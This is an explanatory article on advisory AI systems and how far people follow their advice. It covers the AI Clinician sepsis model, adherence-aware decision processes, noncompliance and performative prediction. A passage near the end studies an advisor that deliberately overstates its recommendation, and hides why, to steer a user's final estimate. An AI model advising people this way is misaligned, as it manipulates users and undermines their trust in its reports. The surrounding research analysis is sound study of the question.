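# Advisory AI systems and what people do with their advice

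## What an advisory AI system is and what it leaves out

An advisory AI system is a program that recommends an action or reports a prediction and leaves a person to decide and act. A treatment tool suggests a drug dose, and a doctor sets the pump. Forecasting software suggests an order quantity, and a merchant places the order. A chatbot answers a question about a headache, and the person who asked decides whether to go to the emergency department or stay at home. A thermostat is not an advisory system, because it switches the heating on and off itself.

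The chain therefore has four links: a situation, advice about it, a human action, and an outcome. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes the version now standard in health care. An algorithm takes in electronic data and outputs a recommendation. A clinician weighs the recommendation against other information, including what they learn from examining and talking to the patient, and then accepts it or makes their own decision instead. Acting against a recommendation is called an override.

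An advisory AI system recommends an action, and a person decides whether to take it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) observe in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* that most algorithmic recommendations nevertheless come from an optimisation problem that assumes perfect implementation. Under this full-adherence assumption, the user carries out every recommendation exactly, now and at every later step.

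### Sepsis and the Markov decision process

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that develops when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. Doctors support the patient's falling blood pressure with intravenous fluids, which refill the circulation, and vasopressors, which tighten the blood vessels. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) note in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that the right balance between the two is still debated. That makes the problem attractive for a machine that can learn from thousands of past cases.

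The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, a research prototype that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built from intensive-care records and described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). It is old, but its construction is easy to follow and newer sepsis models keep much of its structure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program works out a strategy from the rewards that follow actions.

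Underneath lies a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of repeated decisions under uncertainty. It has a set of states (the conditions the patient can be in), a set of actions, and for each state and action the probabilities of the states that may come next. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the patient got there. Each transition brings a reward, and a discount factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that arrive later. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

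$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \lambda^t r_t\right],$$

and solving the process means finding the policy with the highest return.

A doctor makes up to two decisions, four hours apart, about an invented patient with low blood pressure. Survival scores 1, death scores 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. The doctor can first give a large volume of fluid or start a low dose of vasopressor. Fluid leads directly to the final outcome, and 60% of such patients survive. The vasopressor moves the patient into a new state, "on vasopressor", where raising the dose saves 90% of patients and stopping it saves 40%. One finds the optimal policy by working backwards from the second decision. Raising the dose is the best second action, with a value of 0.9, so starting the vasopressor has a value of 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 at the first decision, compared with 0.6 for fluid. The optimal policy therefore recommends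 the vasopressor.

But the 0.891 depends on someone raising the dose four hours later. If the doctor on the next shift habitually stops the drug, starting it is worth only 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and fluid would have been the better advice. The patient is worse off even though the first doctor followed the recommendation exactly, so the full-adherence assumption has to cover later steps.

### How the AI Clinician learned its doses and how its developers scored it

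The training records covered 17,083 admissions to the intensive-care units of one Boston teaching hospital. The developers summarised each patient every four hours with 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory values, and grouped similar summaries into 750 states. They sorted the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five bands each, which gives 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died, with a discount factor of 0.99. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often each action in each state was followed by each next state, leaving out transitions that appeared fewer than five times. They then solved for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. Patients would receive less fluid and more vasopressor under this policy than the doctors had given.

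To evaluate the policy without trying it on patients, the developers used off-policy evaluation, which estimates the return of one policy from data that another policy produced. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives each recorded stay a weight. At every step, the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded dose is divided by the probability that doctors chose it, and the weight is the product of these ratios over the stay. A policy that always picks one dose would give a weight of zero to any stay in which doctors chose differently even once, so the developers had theirs choose the recommended dose 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other doses. If doctors gave patients in some state the recommended dose 5% of the time and another dose half the time, a step with the recommended dose would multiply the stay's weight by 0.99/0.05, or about 20, while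 a step with the more common dose would multiply it by at most 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, roughly a thousandth as much.

On a separate set of 79,073 admissions from 128 hospitals, this procedure valued the AI policy at 84.5 and the doctors' own practice at 56.9, on a scale from −100 to 100. The first figure estimates how patients would fare if they had a 99% chance of receiving the recommended dose at every four-hour step. The remaining 1% is spread across all other doses for statistical convenience, without favouring the ones a sceptical doctor would choose.

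In the same paper, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. Vasopressor doses matched about 58% of the time and fluid doses about 36%. These figures measure how often doctors' choices coincided with the model's, not compliance, because no doctor in the records had seen a recommendation. Patients whose doses matched may have differed from the rest in other ways.

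Critics pointed out that, under the same kind of scoring, a policy of giving no drugs at all often beat the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the estimator discards those who received drugs, so a no-drug policy gets its score from the healthiest patients. They denied that this bias explained the AI policy's score, since that policy recommends plenty of vasopressor. But they accepted that where the two policies differ, the records support little inference about either. They also wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" as a medical device and that they had evaluated it only retrospectively, never interactively with patients.

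A later safety test also relied only on the records. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure. Human clinicians had made one of these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points. The original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079 of those points, and a version retrained with penalties did so at 18,929. These figures compare what clinicians did with what the system recommended, so they leave out how a doctor would respond to the recommendation. A doctor might catch a hazardous suggestion or reject a safe one, and Festor and colleagues say that users' decisions to act on advice or dismiss it need more work.

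Following advice also involves timing, and real decisions don't arrive every four hours. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, which reports a simulated trial, found that forcing irregular decisions into a fixed schedule can produce models that suit only that schedule. It also found that standard retrospective evaluation misses this weakness when the test data have been forced into the same schedule.

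### The response model and the consequence model

Two models would connect advice to its outcome. A response model gives the probability $P(a \mid s, z)$ that a person takes action $a$ in situation $s$ after seeing advice $z$. A consequence model gives the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that situation $s$ develops into $s'$, for each action $a$ that someone could take.

The AI Clinician has a consequence model, its table of transition probabilities, but no response model. Its developers checked the table by generating 2.5 million virtual stays, and predicted mortality was 22.47%, against an actual 22.5%. The match is close, but the virtual patients received the doctors' usual doses, so the check provides little evidence about patients on the doses the system recommends.

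Without a response model, a developer cannot foresee that users will ignore advice, follow half of it or misread it. Habli and colleagues point out that the AI Clinician disregards a patient's earlier states and so could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose. A cautious doctor might go halfway, to a dose that nobody evaluated. (The experiments described below examine how clinicians react to sepsis advice.) The system can recommend a new dose four hours later based on the patient's state at that point, but its original ranking of doses did not account for the doctor departing from its advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of clinicians built around the AI Clinician, starts from the observation that recommendations have an impact only if somebody implements them. Users can also make the opposite error, called over-reliance or automation bias, and follow advice that they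 should have rejected.

The simplest response model has a single number in it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet call the user's existing habits the baseline policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$: what the user does in each situation when not following the advice. The adherence level $\theta$ is the probability that the user does what the system recommended instead. Mixing the two gives the effective policy, which is what actually gets done:

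$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}.$$

At $\theta = 1$ the user always follows the advice, and at $\theta = 0$ the advice has no effect. Even when $\theta$ is high, few patients may receive the whole recommended course. The AI Clinician's records ran for up to 72 hours, or 18 four-hour windows. If $\theta = 0.9$ in each window and the clinician's habits always differ from the advice, only $0.9^{18}$, or about 15% of patients, would receive the whole course. A developer does not need to know $\theta$ beforehand. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) presents an algorithm that learns it from how often the user follows the advice. Richer response models let the probability vary with the situation, the action or the wording of the advice.

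A missing or faulty consequence model leads to a different failure, in which the user follows the advice and the situation then changes in a way the system did not predict. In an example from Habli and colleagues, electronic records cannot capture some of the fluid a patient loses, so a system could recommend more fluid when a clinician can see that the patient is already waterlogged. A learned model does not by itself remove this danger. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of systems that learn how patients change under treatment, warns that a wrong simulator can amplify bias because the underlying data reflect physicians' behaviour and how they select patients for treatment.

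Systems that only predict have a related problem, because people may act on a prediction and so change the outcome it predicts. Such a prediction is called performative. For example, if a team withdraws treatment because a system forecast that the patient would die, and the patient then dies, the forecast counts as correct. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*, list outcomes shaped by earlier decisions among the data problems of sepsis AI. They also ask whether some apparent self-fulfilling prophecies are cases in which clinicians correctly recognised that a patient was dying. The records alone may not be enough to distinguish the two.

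A consequence model's predictions can also be shown directly to the user. Lawton and colleagues suggest that a system might show the predicted effect of each treatment option for the clinician and patient to discuss, without recommending one.

### Value if obeyed and value in use

Write $Y(a)$ for the outcome that would follow action $a$. The value if obeyed is the expected outcome if users carried out the recommended actions exactly:

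$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y(\text{recommended action})\,].$$

The value in use is the expected outcome when real users see the advice and may follow, change or ignore it:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y(\text{the action the user takes after seeing the recommendation})\,].$$

Della Penna (2026), in *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?*, defines both formally and proves that they coincide when every recommendation is carried out, since the two expressions then contain the same action. To see what happens otherwise, subtract the first from the second. Patients whose doctors complied cancel out, and what remains is

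$$P(\text{override}) \times \mathbb{E}[\,Y(\text{action taken}) - Y(\text{recommended action}) \mid \text{override}\,].$$

This is zero if nobody overrides the advice. It can also be zero by chance, when the effects of good and bad overrides cancel out, but only full adherence guarantees it whatever effects the treatments have.

Doctors' overrides can raise or lower the number of patients a policy saves. Suppose a policy would save 85 of 100 patients if doctors always followed it, but they override it for 40. The recommended doses would have saved 34 of those 40. If the doctors' own choices save 28 of them, the policy's value in use is 79 patients saved. If the doctors override mainly when they notice something missing from the records, and save 38 of the 40, its value in use is 89.

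Della Penna gives an extreme version of the second case. Two equally common kinds of patient need different treatments, and the clinician can tell them apart but the system can't. Any single treatment the system could impose would succeed half the time, while a recommendation that prompts the clinician to use their own judgement would succeed every time. The example assumes a perfect clinician, so it proves only that discretion can do better than obedience, not that it usually does.

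Which quantity to measure depends on the purpose. Della Penna recommends the value in use when future patients will be treated under the existing workflow, including its overrides. The value if obeyed suits a researcher who wants to know which treatment is best, perhaps for a future system with direct control. It is misleading for a developer to measure the value if obeyed and report it as the benefit of installing the tool.

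### Why developers leave the response out

The first reason is that hospital records from before a system existed contain no reactions to its advice. They hold situations, actions and outcomes, but the $z$ in the response model is missing from every row, and more records of the same kind would not supply it. Learning how people respond to advice requires showing it to them. The consequence model has a milder shortage of data. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) states that records reveal outcomes only for treatments that patients received. Doctors' habits vary, however, so the records provide at least some comparisons between treatments.

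Testing an advisory system in live use is slow and expensive, and in intensive care it puts patients at risk, whereas an offline score needs only a database and a computer. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) calls online evaluation impossible because its developers do not test on live patients. It reports offline measures instead, including how often the policy agrees with the clinician. Agreement is an odd measure of an advisor's worth, since advice that always matched the clinician's decision would change nothing. Prospective testing is also uncommon beyond research prototypes. According to the review *Transforming sepsis management*, prospective clinical trials support fewer than 10% of the AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved.

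Some researchers also think it safer for an advisor to have no model of its user, a view with its own section later on.

To train or test an advisory system without waiting for people to respond, developers can write a simulated user, a program that stands in for the human. This makes the value in use easy to compute, but the result holds for real users only as far as the program behaves like them. Checking that requires observing real people, which the developers had hoped to avoid.

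## Theory: advice that is only partly followed

A developer with a response model, even one that consists of a single number, can choose advice to suit the user. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet do this with what they call an adherence-aware Markov decision process. They start from an ordinary Markov decision process, add the user's baseline policy and an adherence level $\theta$, and look for the recommendations that maximise the return of the effective policy:

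$$\max_{\pi_{\text{alg}}} R\big(\theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

Maximising $R(\pi_{\text{alg}})$ alone, as the AI Clinician's developers did, solves this problem only for $\theta = 1$.

### A five-state example

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet illustrate the difference with a five-state process in which the only uncertainty is what the user will do. The user starts in state 1 and moves to state 2 or state 3. State 3 leads to state 4. State 2 gives a reward of 0.1 once, and the user then chooses between state 4 and state 5. States 4 and 5 are permanent. State 4 gives a reward of 1 in every period, and state 5 gives −1. The user habitually goes through state 3, but a user who reached state 2 would habitually go on to state 5. State 2 could stand for a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing.

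Take a discount factor of 0.5. Without advice, the user reaches state 4 after two steps and earns 0.25 + 0.125 + ..., which adds up to 0.5. An obedient user does better by going through state 2 to state 4, because the extra 0.1 is worth 0.05 after discounting and brings the return to 0.55. This route is therefore what an ordinary optimisation recommends. If users follow each recommendation with probability $\theta$, its return is

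$$R(\theta) = 0.5 + \theta(\theta - 0.95).$$

At 80% adherence the return is 0.38, and at 50% it is 0.275. Both are worse than the 0.5 users get with no advice.

Out of 100 users with 80% adherence, 80 go to state 2 as recommended and gain 0.05 each, or 4 in total. But 16 of those 80 then revert to habit and end up in state 5, where each gets −0.5 instead of 0.5. They lose 16 in total, which leaves the group with a net loss of 12. The advice leads users into a state that they would never have visited without it and that they handle badly on their own.

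The return formula gives more than 0.5 only if $\theta$ is above 0.95. (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet print a separate formula for the point at which the best advice switches, which yields 0.9 here. It appears to lack a factor of two, because working backwards from state 2 gives 0.95, in agreement with the return formula.) More adherence can also lower the return. Raising $\theta$ from 10% to 40% reduces it from 0.415 to 0.28, because more users enter state 2 and most of them still leave it the wrong way.

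### Computing the best advice

Let $v(s)$ be the best achievable value of state $s$ for a user with adherence $\theta$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of actually taking action $a$ there, including everything that follows. If the user's habit in each state is a single action, the values satisfy

$$v(s) = \max_a \big[\theta\, Q(s,a) + (1-\theta)\, Q(s,\pi_{\text{base}}(s))\big], \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \lambda \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

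Only the first term in the brackets depends on the recommendation, so the best recommendation is still the action with the highest $Q$ whenever $\theta$ is above zero. Adherence changes the advice through $v(s')$, which is the value of each later state given what this user will do there, rather than what an obedient user would do.

How much non-adherence it takes to make advice fail depends on the numbers. In the invented example of the patient with low blood pressure, suppose the doctor on the next shift raises the vasopressor dose with probability $\theta$ and otherwise stops the drug. Starting the vasopressor is then worth $0.99\,(0.9\,\theta + 0.4\,(1-\theta))$, which is more than the 0.6 for fluid whenever $\theta$ is above about 0.41. The advice to start the vasopressor is therefore still right if the next doctor stops the drug half the time, whereas the advice in the five-state example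 fails as soon as users ignore one recommendation in twenty.

Standard methods can efficiently solve the adherence-aware problem once it is rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process. To do this, one replaces each action's transition probabilities with a mixture that gives weight $\theta$ to the recommended action and $1-\theta$ to the user's baseline policy, and mixes the rewards in the same way. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that some optimal recommendation policy always gives the same advice in the same state, so the tool needs neither randomness nor a memory of earlier states. These results assume finitely many states and actions, correct transition probabilities, and a known $\theta$ and baseline policy.

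Sometimes the adjustment is unnecessary. If an action affects the immediate reward but not the next state, as with a series of unrelated patients who each need one decision, the best advice is the same at every $\theta$. If the user's habits already achieve the best possible value from a given state, recommending the habit there is optimal at every $\theta$. Every process also has a threshold below 1, and the ordinary advice remains optimal when $\theta$ is above it, but real users may fall below it.

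### How much a developer can lose by ignoring adherence

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1 and any number $M$, there is a decision process in which the ordinary optimal advice leaves users at least $M$ worse off than no advice. The proof takes the five-state example and moves the discount factor towards 1, so that the penalty for a permanent stay in state 5 keeps growing. But the reward for a permanent stay in state 4 grows at the same rate, so the loss as a share of the return without advice approaches $2\theta(1-\theta)$, which is never more than a half. The theorem rules out a fixed limit on the absolute loss, but it doesn't show how often real problems resemble the example.

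Advice computed for the correct $\theta$ cannot do worse than no advice, because the system can always recommend the user's own habits. Its return also never falls as $\theta$ rises, whereas the return of fixed advice can fall, as in the example.

To see more typical losses, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet solved two small problems numerically, with a discount factor of 0.99. In one, a machine wears out through a series of conditions, and the operator can wait or repair it. A working machine earns 20 per period, a machine under repair earns 18 or 10, and a broken one earns nothing. In the other, a patient has five levels of illness and may die. Each period the patient is alive earns 20 on a low drug dose, 15 on a medium one and 10 on a high one, so the aim is to keep the patient alive with as little treatment as possible. The ordinary optimal policy gives a low dose in the two healthiest states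 and a high dose in the other three.

| Problem | User's habit | Ordinary advice stays optimal down to | Largest loss from ignoring adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Always wait | θ = 0.88 | 13.34% |
| Machine | Repair only after a breakdown | not stated; loss about 0.5% down to θ = 0.35 | 4.01% |
| Patient | Always low dose | θ = 0.82 | 6.52% |
| Patient | Always medium dose | θ = 0.51 | 0.97% |
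| Patient | Always high dose | θ = 0.20 | close to 0% |

The losses are measured against the best adherence-aware advice, and they depend heavily on what people usually do when they ignore the advice. A doctor who always gives a high dose in those cases overtreats healthy patients but does not undertreat very ill ones, so a developer who disregards adherence loses almost nothing. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recommend that developers run this kind of check, across several adherence levels, before deploying a tool. The percentages come from simplified processes with fully known probabilities and do not estimate the loss from any real system.

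### Random, hostile and all-or-nothing users

The same number $\theta$ can describe different kinds of users. One might follow each recommendation with probability $\theta$, independently at each step. Another might be hostile and choose how often to comply in each state, anywhere between $\theta$ and 1, to do the most damage. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the same advice is optimal for both. Optimal advice is at least as good as the user's habit in every state, so a hostile user does the most damage by following it with probability $\theta$, the lowest allowed.

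This equivalence holds only for the optimal advice. With the faulty advice from the five-state example and a lower limit of 80%, a hostile user would always follow the first recommendation but follow the second only 80% of the time. The return would be 0.35, compared with 0.38 for the random user.

The best advice also depends on whether doctors decide independently at each step. If a doctor instead decides once, at the start, whether to follow the system for the whole course or not at all, the expected return is $\theta R(\pi_{\text{alg}}) + (1-\theta) R(\pi_{\text{base}})$, and the ordinary optimal advice is best whatever $\theta$ is. With 80% of doctors choosing to follow the system, the five-state example returns 0.54 instead of 0.38. A hospital that knew only its overall adherence rate could not tell which figure applied.

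A user might also be willing to change habits in at most $k$ states, like a doctor who accepts a few changes to current practice. This limit makes the problem much harder. Even for one fixed set of recommendations, finding the $k$ states in which compliance would produce the worst result is APX-hard. This means there is some margin of error that no efficient algorithm can guarantee to stay within, unless a large class of problems believed to be hard turns out to be easy.

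### Overrides that carry information

Partial adherence can also help. In a second version of the five-state example, state 5 gives a higher reward than state 4. The system wrongly recommends going from state 2 to state 4, and the user's habit of going on to state 5 corrects the mistake. At 50% adherence the return is 0.775, above both the 0.55 from full adherence and the 0.5 from habit alone. But if either the recommended policy or the user's habits were optimal, no mixture of them could do better, because the user in the model has no information that the system lacks.

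In Della Penna's example, the clinician has that missing information, because they can tell two kinds of patient apart and the system can't. Prompting the clinician to choose is worth 1, while any treatment the system could assign on its own is worth 1/2. If the clinician identified the kind of patient correctly only with probability $q$, the prompt would be worth $q$, which would still beat direct assignment whenever $q$ is above 1/2.

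An adherence-aware process would misjudge this clinician. In the system's records, the clinician gives each treatment half the time, and either treatment, given to everyone, would succeed half the time. A response model and a consequence model fitted to those averages would predict a success rate of 1/2 when the true rate is 1. Combining the two models in this way assumes that, once the recorded situation is known, the clinician's choice is unrelated to which treatment would work. For a skilled clinician that assumption is false. (The field studies in shops and warehouses described below contain both helpful and harmful overrides.)

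### Learning the value in use or learning the best treatment

Della Penna's example is a bandit problem with noncompliance. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the reward that follows. With noncompliance, the program recommends a treatment, but a person may deliver a different one. Della Penna traces the distinction between recommended and delivered treatments to older medical and social experiments, including job programmes in which some people assigned to take part never showed up. In an earlier paper, Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi found that data on the treatment actually received can speed up learning, but that an algorithm that uses them naively may never match the performance of the best option.

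According to Della Penna, the value in use is a suitable target only if the overrides draw on private information that is legitimate to use. The best treatment is the better target if the findings must still apply after someone redesigns how recommendations reach users. Some patients will care most about how well the system they will actually face performs. Others may object to better outcomes achieved through opaque nudges and gatekeeping, and prefer research that yields a treatment rule they can understand and contest.

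Learning the best treatment from advice data takes an extra step. Suppose 80% of patients receive drug A when the system recommends it, and 30% receive it when the system recommends drug B. Recovery is 56% under the first recommendation and 46% under the second. The 50-point difference in use of drug A produced a 10-point difference in recovery, so dividing 10 by 50 suggests that drug A raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points. This is an instrumental-variable estimate, which uses the recommendation as a source of variation in treatment.

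The division is valid only if the average difference between the drugs is the same for patients whose doctors respond differently to advice. Della Penna's clinician breaks this condition by matching treatments to patients. The division also becomes unstable when advice has little effect on treatment. If the recommendation shifted the use of drug A by only 2 points, an error of 1 point in the recovery rates would become an error of 50 points in the estimated effect. Della Penna's algorithm, BRACE, therefore reports wide intervals until the data show that the calculation is stable. Estimating the value in use requires neither the condition nor the division, because the quantity being estimated is the average outcome under each recommendation.

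### Deciding whom to advise

Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, applies similar ideas to encouragement policies, in which a planner decides whom to encourage but cannot compel anyone. An example is a reminder to renew food benefits. If encouragement affects the outcome only by changing whether people take up the treatment, the gain from encouraging a person with characteristics $x$ is a product:

$$\big[P(\text{treated} \mid \text{encouraged}, x) - P(\text{treated} \mid \text{not encouraged}, x)\big] \times \big[\text{expected benefit of treatment for } x\big].$$

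The first factor comes from the response model and the second from the consequence model. Suppose treatment would raise one group's chance of a good outcome by 40 points, but encouragement raises that group's take-up by only 10 points. In a second group, treatment would raise the chance of a good outcome by 10 points, and encouragement raises take-up by 60. Encouragement therefore improves the average chance of a good outcome by 4 points in the first group and 6 in the second, so a planner with a limited budget who maximised the total would pass over the people who need treatment most.

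In US data on reminders for food benefits, Zhou finds that responsiveness to the reminders matched the benefit of treatment less closely for nonwhite recipients, and that simple targeting could open substantial gaps in access. Zhou therefore recommends measuring fairness by who ends up receiving treatment, since equal rates of encouragement can still produce unequal take-up. The right remedy also depends on what causes the gap. In a second case study, on supervised release before trial, Zhou reports that small changes to a simple scoring rule could more than halve the disparities in supervision while worsening outcomes comparatively little.

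Separating the two factors also helps with algorithmic advice. An algorithm usually gives the same recommendation to everyone with the same recorded characteristics, so there is no record of how doctors would have responded to the opposite one. With Zhou's approach, only the doctor's response has to be guessed, because the effects of treatment can still be estimated from patients who did and did not receive it. That estimate again assumes that doctors do not choose treatments using unrecorded information about the patient. The approach also assumes that people respond to a new recommendation policy as they did to the old one, and Zhou considers it most suitable for small changes to existing advice.

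### Learning how often users follow advice

So far $\theta$ has been an input. The algorithm in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* estimates it during use, as the share of recommendations that the user has followed. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a running estimate of $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state, and it assumes that the best action will follow there. The adherence-aware version instead uses the target

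$$r + \lambda\big[\hat\theta \max_{a'} Q(s',a') + (1-\hat\theta)\, Q(s',\pi_{\text{base}}(s'))\big],$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the current estimate of adherence. For the patient on a vasopressor, the best next action is worth 0.9 and the habitual one 0.4. With $\hat\theta = 0.7$, the algorithm values that state at 0.75 before discounting, where ordinary Q-learning would use 0.9.

The paper proves that the estimates converge to the optimal values. The proof requires a constant $\theta$, a known baseline policy with one habitual action per state, bounded rewards, and enough repetition of every state and action. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out a further weakness of counting, which is that nobody can tell whether the user followed the advice when it matches the user's habit. If the two match on 50 of 100 occasions, and the user follows half of the other 50 recommendations, a simple count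 gives an adherence of 75% when the true figure is 50%.

*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets adherence vary with both the state and the recommended action. The system can also stay silent, in which case the user acts from habit. Here $\theta(s,a)$ has a slightly different meaning. It is the total probability that the user takes action $a$ after the system recommends it. If a doctor would choose a drug 60% of the time unprompted, and $\theta(s,a)$ is 0.3, recommending the drug halves its use. Advice can therefore make the recommended action less likely, which gives the system a reason to stay silent.

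A second reason is that constant advice annoys people. Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty $\beta$ from the reward each time the system speaks. They prove that the resulting policy gives advice only where following the best advice policy from that point on is worth at least $\beta$ more than leaving the user alone until the end. Raising $\beta$ therefore limits advice to the moments when it matters most. The system gives no advice when the user is already doing well, or is doing badly but is unlikely to listen.

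Chen and colleagues give a learning algorithm for the case in which only adherence is unknown. It starts by assuming that users follow all advice, computes the best advice for that case, and lowers its estimates of adherence as overrides accumulate. The method relies on the best achievable value rising with adherence, which holds as long as recommending an action never makes it less likely than giving no recommendation would. The algorithm eventually settles on good advice, but its first users receive advice designed for full adherence. In the five-state example with a true adherence of 80%, they would get 0.38 instead of 0.5 until the estimate fell far enough.

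The guarantees are also weak at realistic sizes. With $H$ steps per episode, $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of episodes in which the advice falls short of the optimum by more than $\epsilon$ is at most of order $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$. The bound for a general-purpose method of the same type is larger by a factor of $H$. For a problem the size of the AI Clinician's, with 18 steps, 750 states and 25 actions, the first expression comes to about 4.6 billion episodes even at $\epsilon = 1$. Worst-case bounds usually overstate how much data an algorithm needs, but this one is too large to give a hospital any practical assurance. If the environment and the user's habits are unknown as well, Chen and colleagues have a second algorithm that explores first and then produces near-optimal advice for every value of $\beta$ at once. Its bound is of order $H^5SA/\epsilon^2$.

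### When adherence depends on the advice

The main weakness of a fixed $\theta$ is that people do not treat all advice alike. A doctor may accept a small change in dose and reject a large one. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend their model to cover this, with a separate adherence level for each state and action, and the problem still reduces to an ordinary decision process. (Experiments described below fit such response models to how people behaved.)

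This extension changes the advice even when there is only one decision. Suppose a doctor's usual dose saves 50% of patients, a moderate increase saves 70% and a large increase saves 90%. If the doctor would accept the large increase 20% of the time and otherwise give the usual dose, recommending it saves 58%. If the doctor would accept the moderate increase 70% of the time, recommending that saves 64%, so it is the better recommendation even though the large increase would save more patients if it were always accepted.

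Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also allow for uncertainty about $\theta$. If it lies somewhere in an interval, the advice with the best worst case is the advice for the lowest value in the interval, so a developer needs only a reliable lower limit. But in the five-state example, a developer who follows this rule and knows only that $\theta$ is between 0.8 and 1 would recommend the user's habits, and users who always follow the advice would lose the extra 0.05.

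Adherence is harder to model when it changes over time. Good advice may build trust and a visible mistake may destroy it, so each recommendation can affect how people respond to later ones. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet conjecture that a full model of this feedback would be intractable for problems with many stages. They suggest re-estimating $\theta$ from recent behaviour instead. This would detect a loss of trust after it happened, but would not predict that a particular recommendation would cause one.

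*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a user who averages numerical estimates from several sources, weighting each by how much they trust the source. This replaces the assumption that users either follow advice or revert to habit. Suppose the user's own estimate is 100, the advisor wants the final figure to be 120, and the user gives the advisor's number twice as much weight as their own. If the advisor recommends 120, the user settles on about 113. If it recommends 130, the user settles on 120. The user adopts neither recommendation, so a count of followed recommendations would show zero adherence, even though the second recommendation moved the estimate by 20.

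The user may also ask a personal AI assistant for a second opinion. If the advisor can predict what the assistant will say but not whether the user will ask it, the best recommendation moves away from the assistant's answer. Suppose the assistant would say 90, the user would give that answer three times as much weight as their own view, and there is an even chance that the user asks. The best recommendation is then 139. The user ends at 126 without the assistant and at 108 with it, and no single recommendation could bring the user to 120 in both cases. Recommending 139 instead of 130 reduces the average squared error from 112.5 to 90.

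Liu and Sinchaisri make the user's response depend on the content of the advice, but they still hold the user's trust fixed. The advisor in this example recommends 139 when it wants 120, and they assume the user does not notice or reason about why. Their experiment with 69 people offers little evidence on this assumption. A simpler form of counteracting advice reduced the average forecast error, but participants had few chances to detect it because it appeared in only 5 of 32 main rounds. If users noticed and gave the advisor only as much weight as their own view, then under the same formula, even with no assistant involved, the advisor would have to recommend 140 where 130 had been enough.

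## Theory: predictions that change the outcome they predict

Performative predictions, which change the outcomes they predict, also change the data that developers learn from. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes this as a shift in the data in response to a model's deployment. A developer fits a model to past cases, people act on its predictions, and later cases differ from the cases the model was fitted to.

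Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, explain the usual measure of a model's error under these conditions, the performative risk. Let $D(\phi)$ be the distribution of patients' features $x$ and outcomes $y$ after a hospital deploys the model $f_\phi$, and let $\ell$ score the error of a prediction. The performative risk is

$$PR(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(\phi)}\big[\ell(f_\phi(x), y)\big].$$

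Ordinary training uses a fixed distribution in place of $D(\phi)$. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) deals with outcome performativity, the case most relevant to medicine, in which the outcome depends on both the patient's features and the prediction.

A model can have a low performative risk even when patients do badly. Suppose doctors withdrew life support from everyone whom a model expected to die, and nobody survived withdrawal. A model that predicted death for every patient would then always be correct, and every patient would die. Conversely, a useful warning may turn out to be wrong. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, point out that a warning of high risk succeeds when someone acts on it and the predicted event does not happen.

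### A poor prognosis after cardiac arrest

Many patients resuscitated after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma. Doctors use brain scans, recordings of electrical brain activity and other tests to predict whether they will recover, and may withdraw life-sustaining treatment if the prognosis is poor. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes patients who would have recovered with continued treatment from those who would have had a poor outcome anyway. The prediction changes the outcome only for the first group, but both groups die after withdrawal and their records look the same.

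Suppose a test gives a poor prognosis to 100 patients, and 10 of them would have recovered with continued treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100, all of them die and the test appears to have made no mistakes.

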